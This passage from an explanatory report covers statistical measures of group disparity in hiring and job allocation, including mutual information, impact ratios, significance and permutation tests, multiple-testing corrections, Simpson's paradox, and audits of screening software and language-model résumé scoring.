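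Measures that compare decisions with applicants' true suitability have a different problem when few applicants are qualified. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, generated all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 people by group, true class and predicted class. When few people truly belonged to the positive class, the gap between the groups' true positive rates could take only a few values, so it was often exactly zero. The difference in selection rates did not have this problem. It was also among the steadiest measures when they trained six kinds of classifier on US income data and varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%. Their enumeration treats every division as equally likely, but real classifiers don't produce them all equally often. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about a zero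 gap in true positive rates when only a handful of applicants are qualified.

### Comparing pairs and comparing the whole

Two hypothetical employers each hire equal numbers from four groups into four job classes of equal size. At the paired employer, groups A and B are each split evenly between the same two classes, and C and D are each split evenly between the other two. At the specialised employer, each group has 83% of its hires in one class, which is different for each group, and the rest spread evenly over the other three.

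| | Paired employer | Specialised employer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Mean pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Largest pairwise divergence | 1.00 | 0.58 |

At the paired employer, two of the six pairs of groups have identical job distributions and the other four have no jobs in common, so the mean pairwise divergence is 4/6, or about 0.67 bits. At the specialised employer, every pair has a divergence of 0.58 bits. The specialised employer is therefore less stratified by the pairwise mean, although it is more stratified by mutual information.

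A pairwise divergence can't exceed 1 bit, however many other groups there are, while mutual information measures how well a job distinguishes all four groups. At the paired employer, knowing someone's job rules out two groups but doesn't help choose between the other two, so the best guess is right half the time, compared with 83% of the time at the specialised employer. Because both measures have the data processing property and they rank the employers differently, no group-blind reshuffle can turn either employer's allocation into the other's.

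Žliobaitė, after conversations with legal experts, recommends reporting the largest of the comparisons, which would put the paired employer first.

### Exclusion from every job

Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups. The employer hires everyone from one group, placing 25 in each of four job classes, and nobody from the other three. Among those hired, the mutual information between group and job is zero because they all belong to the same group. The other groups have no job distributions, so their Jensen-Shannon divergence and dissimilarity index are undefined. A program that skips undefined values could therefore report no stratification.

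Because group determines who is hired, the mutual information between group and being hired equals the entropy of a 25–75 split, 0.81 bits. The impact ratio is zero for each excluded group.

Even this measure can be low when an employer completely excludes a group. If the employer hires only 10 of the favored group's 100 applicants, and still nobody else, the impact ratio remains zero, but the mutual information falls to 0.051 bits, almost the same as for two equally sized groups with selection rates of 50% and 25%.

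### Who gets the better jobs

Suppose a hospital hires 80 doctors and 20 janitors from group A, and 20 doctors and 80 janitors from group B. Mutual information and D have the same values as in the example with engineers and support staff, and neither would change if the hospital swapped the two jobs.

The Wasserstein distance in pay would stay the same too. Pooling selection rates across jobs can also hide this kind of difference. Bommasani and colleagues point out that software could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses while the pooled rates for men and women matched.

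Žliobaitė argues against using mutual information to quantify discrimination, partly because it has no sign to show which group is favored. But averaging a signed measure over many jobs can mislead, because a gap in favor of group A in one job cancels a gap in favor of group B in another. The values of an unsigned measure cannot cancel this way. Reporting mutual information alongside each group's average pay avoids both problems.

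### Gaps in scores and gaps in selection

Screening software often produces scores, and many researchers measure differences between groups' scores without working out whom an employer would select. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested whether such measures predict actual gaps in selection, using ten language models and two tasks. In the hiring task, the models judged whether résumés suited one of four real job listings. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, which the candidates' names indicated. The researchers ranked candidates by the models' scores, selected the top few, and repeated this to obtain selection rates. In the other task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

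For each group, they compared the gap in selection rates with four measures of the gap in scores: the difference in averages, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the Wasserstein distance (which they call earth mover's distance) and the rank-biserial correlation. The rank-biserial correlation pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, then takes the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher minus the share in which the second group's does. The table gives each measure's correlation with the gap in selection rates.

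| Measure of the scores | Résumés | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Wasserstein distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For the résumés, the first three measures were of almost no use, and the correlations for the averages and the Wasserstein distance were not significantly different from zero. An employer choosing a model by these measures could pick one with larger selection gaps than the alternatives. The correlations were also positive for some groups and negative for others.

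Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions may explain the failure. The models gave most résumés similar scores and a few résumés very low ones, while the essay scores were more balanced. A few very low scores can make a comparison of averages misleading. In an invented example, nine in ten of group A's résumés score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, while all of group B's score 0.94. B's average is higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.86. But if an employer picks one candidate at random from each group and hires the one with the higher score, A's candidate gets the job 90% of the time.

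The success of the rank-biserial correlation is partly to be expected, because it uses the same ordering that decides who is selected, including when there are eight candidates and one or two places. With one candidate from each group and one place, it equals the gap in selection rates exactly (here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). An auditor who knows how many candidates the employer will take can calculate the selection gap directly, which is simpler. These selections were simulated, so no recruiter could overrule the scores.

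Scores and decisions sometimes favor the same group. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, includes a hiring comparison in which Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of profiles with names suggesting white men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting Black women. The impact ratio was 0.774, and the scores differed in the same direction. This was the only one of 34 comparisons with a ratio below four-fifths, and it was based on 24 invented profiles.

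### Should group shares matter?

Žliobaitė also objects that mutual information understates moderate discrimination and depends on the sizes of the groups and the share of favorable decisions. The evidence comes from simulations of 10,000 records each. Žliobaitė gave each record a random score and a group, then reassigned the groups in a chosen fraction of the records so that the favored group had the highest scores. That fraction was the true level of discrimination, which a good measure should recover.

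When the protected group was 90% of the population and 90% of decisions were favorable, mutual information and the rate difference were both near zero even under full discrimination. Everyone in the favored group gets a favorable decision, but so do 89% of the protected group, so the rate difference is only 11 percentage points and the mutual information is 0.016 bits. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the groups raises it only to 0.034. Žliobaitė therefore recommends the normalised difference, which is 1 in this case because it divides the rate difference by the largest value possible with the same group sizes and overall rate of favorable decisions.

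That value shows that the gap could not be wider with so few unfavorable decisions, but the gap can still be small. The normalised difference also depends on group shares, even when the selection rates stay the same. The following table shows this for 1,000 applicants and selection rates of 50% for A and 25% for B. The third column gives the number of jobs that would move from A to B if the employer equalised the rates without adding jobs.

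| B's share of applicants | Shortfall | Jobs that would change hands | Mutual information | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 11.9 | 0.009 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 125 | 62.5 | 0.049 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 237.5 | 11.9 | 0.010 | 0.32 |

The impact ratio is 0.5 and the rate difference is 25 points in every row. These are the right measures of how the employer treats a member of B, because that person's chances do not depend on how many others from B applied. But a measure of total harm should depend on group shares, as the shortfall does, because the same gap affects more people when the group is larger.

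Mutual information is low when either group is small, so it doesn't measure total harm in this sense. If a favored 50 people in a pool of 1,000 have twice the selection rate of everyone else, mutual information is only 0.010 bits, even though 950 people are at a disadvantage. It behaves more like the number of jobs that would change hands, which is also low when either group is small. But it doesn't count jobs either, because it grows roughly with the square of the gap in selection rates.

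Segregation researchers have had a similar debate about comparisons over time. *The Invariance Properties of the Mutual Information Index of Multigroup Segregation* (2009) distinguishes two requirements that others had proposed. One is that a measure should not change when the groups' shares of all students change but each group's distribution across schools stays the same. The other is that it should not change when the sizes of schools change but each school's ethnic make-up stays the same.

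*Scale-Invariant Measures of Segregation* (Frankel and Volij, 2005) adopted the former requirement and derived the symmetric Atkinson index from it and some further axioms. For two groups, the index is 1 − Σ √(P(j) × Q(j)), which is 0.2 for the original A and B. Between 1987 and 2006, ethnic groups became more similarly distributed across US public schools. The Atkinson indices fell sharply, while most other indices rose or fell only slightly. The Atkinson indices better measure whether schools sorted the groups less. A rise in mutual information over the same period can also be correct, because it reflects how much one can learn about a pupil's ethnicity from their school in a more diverse population.

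Kujundzic and Pieters want a measure unaffected by changes in either the sex ratio of the workforce or the sizes of occupations. They reject the usual claim that changes in the sex ratio don't affect D, because D stays the same only if women who join the workforce spread across occupations exactly as the existing women do. Robert Blackburn and colleagues called such circumstances "so implausible" that the property is almost meaningless. Whether the equivalent assumption is plausible in hiring depends on how the employer selects applicants. If everyone above a pass mark gets through, doubling the applicants from B can leave every selection rate unchanged. If the number of places is fixed, more applicants from B will usually lower the rates for both groups.

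They solve this by rescaling the rows and columns of each table in turn until all the tables have the same totals, and then calculating D. In their invented labour market, D and mutual information both fall between the two years, but D is 0.58 in both years after rescaling to equal numbers of men and women and occupations of equal size. Across real countries, they found a much weaker relationship between income per head and segregation after rescaling. The rescaled figure isolates the association between sex and occupation, but it describes a hypothetical workforce instead of the people actually employed.

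Some harms, such as isolation, depend directly on group shares. Researchers measure isolation by the average share of people's own group among those around them. *The Isolation index* (Lasso de la Vega and Volij, 2025) provides axioms for such a measure. An employee who is the only member of a group in a department may be isolated even if the employer assigned jobs at random.

Mutual information handles more than two groups directly, as Žliobaitė acknowledges in her survey. For this reason, *MIFair* (2026) uses it to build a family of fairness metrics that cover combinations of attributes and more than two outcomes.

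The table below summarises the properties of the main measures. "Group shares" refers to changes in group sizes while each group's selection rate and job distribution stay the same. The last column refers to reshuffles made without regard to group. For the odds ratio, it refers to movement away from 1 in either direction.

| Measure | Compares | Unaffected by group shares | Unaffected if all selection rates halve | Shows direction | Handles several groups at once | Disparity cannot grow in a reshuffle |
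|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate difference | Selection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Impact ratio | Selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unless outcomes are reversed |
| Odds ratio | Selection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shortfall | Selection | No | No | Yes | No | Unless outcomes are reversed |
| Mutual information, all applicants | Selection and jobs | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual information, hires only | Jobs | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
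| Jensen-Shannon divergence, equal weights | Jobs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dissimilarity index | Jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wasserstein distance in pay | Jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

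## How large a gap chance alone produces

Hiring counts depend partly on chance, which the examples so far have left out. An employer that ignored group entirely would still hire or place the groups at somewhat different rates, and most measures would register that difference as stratification.

### Why random hiring rarely gives zero

Suppose an employer hires five people from group A and five from group B, then fills five engineering and five support jobs by lottery. There are 252 equally likely ways to choose the engineers. In 200 of them, three engineers come from one group and two from the other, and the mutual information between group and job is 0.029 bits. In 50, the engineers split 4–1, which gives 0.278 bits, as in the original A and B example. In the other two, all the engineers come from one group, which gives 1 bit. A lottery that ignores group therefore produces an average of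 0.086 bits.

Mutual information, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the dissimilarity index D are never negative, so chance gaps favoring group A don't cancel those favoring group B when averaged. The rate difference can be positive or negative, and under random hiring it averages zero. If the groups are equally large, it is positive as often as it is negative.

For r groups, c job classes and N hires, random hiring produces average mutual information of about

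(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this from an older result about entropy. Entropy calculated from a sample is too low on average, by about (k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for k categories. Mutual information equals the entropy of the groups plus the entropy of the jobs, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is underestimated the most because the combined table has rc cells. Subtracting it therefore makes mutual information too high on average, by about (rc − 1) − (r − 1) − (c − 1) = (r − 1)(c − 1) times 1/(2N ln 2) bits.

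With four groups and four job classes, the excess is about 0.16 bits for 40 hires and 0.0016 bits for 4,000, so a small employer can look a hundred times as stratified as a large one that behaves identically. The formula is only approximate for small tables, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, report a random baseline of 0.25 bits for a closely related index with 40 hires. Finer categories also increase the excess, which is 19 times as large with ten groups and 20 job titles for the same number of hires.

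The excess produced by chance can be larger than the real association. In Bâ's example, an insurer sorts drivers into three age classes and four classes of claim. The true mutual information is 0.014 bits, but a sample of 100 drivers overstates it by about 0.043 bits on average. Subtracting the expected excess removes most of this bias, and Bâ recommends doing so for samples of up to 200. The corrected figure can be negative, as it is for ten hires with a 3–2 split (0.029 − 0.072 = −0.043 bits). An analyst who averages over many employers should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

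The correction fails when a table has too many cells for the amount of data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, applied it to tables of varying sparsity. The correction averaged 0.114 bits in the least sparse tables and 3.739 bits in the sparsest, where some corrected values fell as low as −3.169 bits. The uncorrected values varied less from run to run in the sparse tables, so a stable estimate can still be badly biased.

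If 100 hires all have different job titles, each title identifies its holder's group, so mutual information equals the entropy of the groups no matter how the employer assigned the jobs. With four groups, that entropy is at most 2 bits, but the correction formula would subtract 2.14 bits. No correction can recover information from such a table, so the analyst needs broader job classes.

### The G-test and permutation tests

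Mutual information converts directly into a standard test of independence, the G-test. Its statistic is

G = 2N × I(G; J) in nats = 2N ln 2 × I(G; J) in bits

The G on the left is the test statistic, not the group. If group and job are independent and every cell has enough expected hires, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. Its mean is also (r − 1)(c − 1), which is the bias formula in other units.

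The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a statistic at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For two groups and two jobs, this requires a G statistic above 3.84. The 100 hires in the original example give 38.5, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce splits as uneven as their 80–20 and 20–80. With four groups and four job classes, the threshold is 16.9, which corresponds to 0.31 bits of mutual information for 40 hires but 0.003 bits for 4,000.

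Correcting mutual information doesn't change whether the test rejects independence, because the correction lowers the statistic and the threshold by the same amount. It does improve the estimate of how strong the association is. Bâ writes that testing with the uncorrected value rejects independence too often, but a later derivation in the same paper shows that it doesn't.

The chi-squared distribution is unreliable when some cells have a low expected count, which is the number of hires they would have under independence. Berrett and Samworth (2021), in *USP*, quote two textbook rules. The first requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. The second requires at least 1 in every cell and less than 5 in no more than 20% of cells. Their table of 300 survey respondents passes only the second. Forty hires spread evenly over 16 cells give an expected count of 2.5 per cell, which fails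 both.

A test meant to wrongly reject independence 1% of the time can do so about 10% of the time, however large the sample. Berrett and Samworth show this with two-by-two tables in which one row and one column are both rare, as when few applicants belong to a group and few get a particular job.

In the lottery for ten jobs, if four of A's five hires become engineers and one of B's five does, the G statistic is 3.85 and its p-value is just under 0.05. But 52 of the 252 possible draws give at least that much mutual information, so the true probability is 21%.

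A permutation test replaces the chi-squared distribution with this kind of count. The analyst keeps each hire's job, shuffles the group labels among the hires and recalculates the index. Listing every shuffle is impractical for larger tables, so the analyst usually takes a random set of perhaps 999. The p-value is the share of tables, including the actual one, whose index is at least as high as the actual table's. If jobs are independent of group, the actual table is equivalent to another random shuffle, so a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. The test also works with D, the Wasserstein distance or any other index.

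The average over the shuffles is a baseline to report beside the index. The segregation package for the statistical language R has a function that calculates such a baseline. The function's documentation, *Calculates expected values when true segregation is zero*, warns that the index is biased upward when samples or groups are small or there are many units. For 877,739 pupils of five racial groups in 2,045 schools, the baseline is 0.007 bits and the actual mutual information is 0.614 bits, so chance explains almost none of that segregation.

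The choice of index still affects what a permutation test can detect. Berrett and Samworth propose a statistic, USP, based on the squared differences between actual and expected counts. Unlike Pearson's chi-squared test, it doesn't divide them by the expected counts. They simulated tables of 100 observations in 40 cells, with the dependence confined to four of the most common cells. USP detected it in 89% of samples, compared with 59% for the G-test and 28% for Pearson's test, both also run as permutation tests. When the dependence was spread over every cell, all three did about equally well.

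### Corrections from segregation research

Researchers who study segregation between workplaces or schools call the same problem small-unit bias. Suppose A and B each make up half of a workforce and an employer assigns people to two-person teams at random. About a quarter of the teams will be all A, a quarter all B and half mixed, so D across teams will be about 0.5. Adding more teams doesn't lower D, because each team still has only two people.

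D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot (2021), in *segregsmall*, distinguish evenness, where every unit has the same mix of people, from randomness, where every unit had the same probability of drawing from each group. Standard indices measure the distance from evenness. Cortese, Falk and Cohen drew attention to the difference in 1976, and Winship proposed a correction for D the next year. Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, extended the idea to other indices. In its usual form, the correction is

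corrected index = (observed − random) / (1 − random)

Here "random" is the average index over many simulations that fill every unit at random, using the overall group shares. For the two-person teams, the corrected index is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. If every team contained members of only one group, the corrected index would be 1.

Between these extremes, the corrected value can differ from the segregation in the underlying probabilities. Suppose 31.25% of teams are all A, 31.25% are all B and 37.5% are mixed. D is 0.625 and the corrected index is 0.25. Half the teams could be filling each place from A with probability ¾ and the other half with probability ¼, which would make D calculated from the probabilities 0.5. Alternatively, an eighth of the teams could be taking only A, an eighth only B and the rest ignoring group, which would make D calculated from the probabilities 0.25. Both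 scenarios produce the same expected shares of all-A, all-B and mixed teams, so data on two-person teams cannot distinguish them, however many teams are observed.

D'Haultfœuille and Rathelot (2017) therefore estimate a range of values consistent with the data, which here would be 0.25 to 0.5. Larger units narrow the range. An earlier method by Rathelot gives a single value by assuming that the probabilities follow a particular family of distributions. Both methods assume that people join a unit independently of one another, which may be false if a team's current members influence whom it hires next. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues provide a test that can detect some violations of this assumption.

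Another approach, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the observed data, measures how much the index rises on average, and subtracts that amount. The segregation package does this, but its documentation advises against relying heavily on the resulting confidence intervals when data are scarce or the index is near zero.

These corrections suit questions about how an employer assigns people. The uncorrected figure is the right one for measuring whether employees work alongside members of other groups, because a team made up entirely of group A offers no such contact, even if its makeup is due to chance.

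### Testing a gap in selection rates

For two selection rates, the usual test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same rate. Let q be the selection rate of the two groups combined, and N₁ and N₂ their numbers of applicants. Then

z = (q₁ − q₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)]

In large samples, chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. Selection rates of 60% and 45% give z = 2.12 with 100 applicants per group and 1.50 with 50. (45% of 50 is 22.5 people, so the actual z would be 1.60 with 22 hires or 1.40 with 23.) The square of z is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which is usually close to the G statistic. With 100 applicants per group, chi-squared is 4.51 and G is 4.53.

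Fisher's exact test is safer for small numbers. It fixes the number of applicants in each group and the total number of hires, then calculates the exact probability of each possible division of the hires between the groups. In effect, it is a permutation test that counts every shuffle. In the EEOC's small-pool example, 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants were hired. A lottery for the 19 places would have given Black applicants three or fewer places 44% of the time. For selection rates of 60% and 45% with 100 applicants per group, the p-value is 0.047 by Fisher's test and 0.034 by the z-test.

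### Statistical and practical significance

A significant gap is not necessarily a large one, because z depends on the number of applicants as well as the rates. The impact ratio doesn't, but it gives no indication of its own precision. A confidence interval shows both the size and the precision. An approximate 95% interval for the impact ratio comes from adding and subtracting

1.96 × √[(1 − q₁)/(N₁q₁) + (1 − q₂)/(N₂q₂)]

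on the scale of the ratio's natural logarithm, then converting back.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 100 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 | 2.12 | 15 |
| 60% and 45% | 50 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| 52% and 50% | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 2.83 | 200 |

With 100 applicants per group and selection rates of 60% and 45%, the interval for the ratio of the rates excludes 1 but includes 0.8. The data are therefore evidence that the underlying rates differ, but not that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths. At the same selection rates, it would take about 1,750 applicants per group to show that the ratio is below four-fifths. With 10,000 applicants per group, the gap of two percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratio is clearly above four-fifths.

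The main argument for requiring both a low ratio and statistical significance is that the ratio alone produces many false alarms. Suppose an employer picks 20 people by lottery from 100 applicants, 50 from each group. The four-fifths rule indicates adverse impact against one group or the other 45% of the time, because even a 12–8 split gives a ratio of 0.67. Also requiring a z of at least 1.96 reduces this to 8%, and using Fisher's test instead reduces it to 2%. With ten times as many applicants and hires, the rule alone gives a false alarm only 7% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact when the groups did not differ, and adding significance tests removed many of these errors.

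Mitratech, a compliance software company, points out that as applicant pools grow, small gaps in selection rates become more likely to be statistically significant and so open to legal challenge. Bommasani and colleagues therefore required a gap to be both large and significant, counting a position as showing adverse impact only if its ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

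Requiring both a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference can miss real disparities. If the true selection rates are 60% and 45%, the chance of a significant result is only slightly better than even with 100 applicants per group, and about one in three with 50. Small employers would often escape scrutiny however they behaved, which was part of the agencies' case in 1978 against making significance the main test. A large employer with a ratio above 0.8 would also escape scrutiny, however large its shortfall in hires.

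Requiring only one of the two criteria would catch more of these cases, but it would bring back the lottery's false alarms and flag trivial gaps at very large employers. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A regulator deciding which records to request can tolerate more false alarms than a court deciding liability. Under either rule, the interval and the shortfall are more informative than a label of "significant" or "not significant".

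### Testing many positions

An analyst who tests 1,000 positions at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant results even if no position has a real difference between the groups. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but the analyst will miss many real differences.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The correction flags the last result at or below its threshold and every result before it.

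For example, suppose ten positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03, 0.04, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8. Six are below 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, because the fourth is below its threshold of 0.02 and all the later ones are above theirs. Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.005 for every position, flags two.

In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Bommasani and colleagues used the corrected figures for their main results but noted that the uncorrected ones may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate individual employers. The number of tests matters more when someone searches through hundreds of positions than when an applicant complains about one position for independent reasons.

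Comparing each group with the one that has the highest observed selection rate adds another problem, because the data determine which group that is. If four equally large groups have the same true selection rate, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by a z of 1.96 or more about 20% of the time. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes that each p-value is valid. A permutation test can fix it if the test identifies the group with the highest rate again after every shuffle.

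### Missing and inferred group labels

All of these calculations require knowing each applicant's group. In the pymetrics data, 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the missing labels and had no access to applicants' names. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who had not reported their race, or assess positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it.

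That argument applies to the numbers of people and positions affected. Selection rates and their ratios could be wrong in either direction, depending on who reports their group. If selected and rejected applicants within each group are equally likely to report, missing labels make the estimated rates noisier but don't bias them. Suppose instead that the true rates are 50% for A and 40% for B, and that 60% of B's selected applicants report their group but only 40% of its rejected applicants do. Of every 100 applicants from B, the data will include 24 who were selected and 24 who were rejected, so the recorded rate will be 50% and the gap will disappear. If B's rejected applicants were more likely to report than its selected ones, the gap would look too large. A bigger sample would not remove either error.

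Some analysts infer applicants' demographic group from names or addresses. Labelling errors that are unrelated to the outcome usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose two groups' true selection rates are 60% and 45%, and 80% of the people labelled as members of each group belong to it. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57% and 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

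Random mislabelling can't raise mutual information either, apart from sampling error, because it changes group labels without regard to outcomes. But labelling errors may be related to outcomes. If recruiters respond to names, for example, the members of a group whose names a program recognises may have different selection rates from the rest of the group, and the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the true one.

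## Taking positions and qualifications into account

An analyst can put all of an employer's applicants in one table, or make a separate table for each position or level of qualification. The choice can change the size of a gap between groups and even its direction.

### Gaps that pooling hides

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for posts as doctors, and another 100 of each apply for posts as nurses. Screening software recommends every man and no woman for the doctors' posts, and every woman and no man for the nurses' posts. Overall, it recommends 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women. When the two groups of applicants are pooled, the impact ratio is 1 and the mutual information between sex and recommendation is zero.

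Conditional mutual information detects the difference. The analyst calculates mutual information separately for each value of a third variable, here the position, and averages the results, weighting each by its share of applications. With S for selection and Z for the third variable,

I(G; S | Z) = Σ P(z) × I(G; S | Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. Anyone who knows the position and the recommendation can tell the applicant's sex with certainty. Each position therefore contributes 1 bit, and so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

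The same thing happens with less extreme differences. If the software recommended 60% of men and 45% of women as doctors, and 45% of men and 60% of women as nurses, each position would have an impact ratio of 0.75, but the pooled ratio would still be 1.

Separating the positions inflates the estimated mutual information, because chance differences between groups add to it in each position. Random selection from 1,000 applicants in two groups produces about 0.0007 bits of mutual information on average. If the same people are spread over 50 positions with 20 applicants each, random selection produces about 0.036 bits of conditional mutual information, more than twice what selection rates of 60% and 45% would give. A permutation test can account for this if the analyst shuffles the group labels only within positions.

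### Gaps that pooling creates

Now suppose one department accepts 20% of its applicants and another accepts 60%, regardless of group. In group A, 80% of applicants apply to the more selective department, while in group B, 80% apply to the other. The overall acceptance rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% for A and 52% for B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54 and, for groups of equal size, the mutual information is 0.044 bits. Given the department, the mutual information is zero.

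An analyst can divide any pooled gap into a part that arises within departments and a part that arises from where people apply. Let w(z) be the share of a group's applicants who choose department z, and q(z) the group's selection rate there. A bar marks the average of the two groups' values. Then

q_A − q_B = Σ w̄(z) × [q_A(z) − q_B(z)] + Σ q̄(z) × [w_A(z) − w_B(z)]

In the example, the part within departments is zero. The other part is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.24, which is the whole gap of 24 percentage points.

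The classic case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the departments separately. Few had a statistically significant gap, and about as many appeared to favor women as men. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. After allowing for this, the researchers found a small but significant advantage for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

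Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
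| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher rate in four of the six departments. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. By the formula above, differences in where men and women applied contributed about 18 points to men's pooled lead of 14 points, and differences in rates within departments reduced it by about 3.5 points.

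Almost all of women's four-point lead in the adjusted averages comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. The mutual information between sex and admission falls from 0.015 bits in the pooled table to about 0.003 bits given the department, and nearly nine tenths of that 0.003 bits comes from department A.

Equal admission rates within departments are good evidence about admissions committees but much weaker evidence about the university as a whole. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields, and a university also decides how many places each field gets. An employer that recruits women mainly for its most competitive jobs could hire men and women at equal rates in every position and still hire a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants overall. The relevant figure depends on whether the question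 covers only the selection decision or also what led people to apply where they did.

### The pymetrics data, position by position

The data Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics show how much pooling can hide. They cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics uses game results from at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so an applicant without a recommendation was unlikely to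 reach a human recruiter.

The company's researchers had earlier found no gaps that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Across 52 models, the average impact ratio for Black candidates compared with white candidates was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The pooled selection rates in the newer data also pass. But US guidelines call for assessing each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues applied their two criteria, a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance, to each position. The table gives the number of positions with adverse impact before and after they corrected for multiple testing. The last two columns use the corrected results.

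| Group | Pooled rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications to those positions | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 39,986 (25.87%) | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 115,317 (14.74%) | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 2,081 (1.56%) | 647 |
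| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 5,232 (0.82%) | 1,519 |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, not of all 1,746. The positions with adverse impact made up a much larger share of applications than of positions. Among Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group, as did 18.53% of Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives these shares as 26% and 15%, but those are shares of applications, not applicants.

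The average gap at these positions, which is the shortfall divided by the number of applications, is 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants, compared with pooled gaps of about 6 and 5 points. For Black applicants, the shortfall in recommendations at these 82 positions is larger than the roughly 9,000 that the pooled rates imply for all their applications. This is partly because pooling offsets these positions with others where Black applicants did comparatively well, and partly because the position-level figure compares them with the most selected group at each position, which is not always white applicants.

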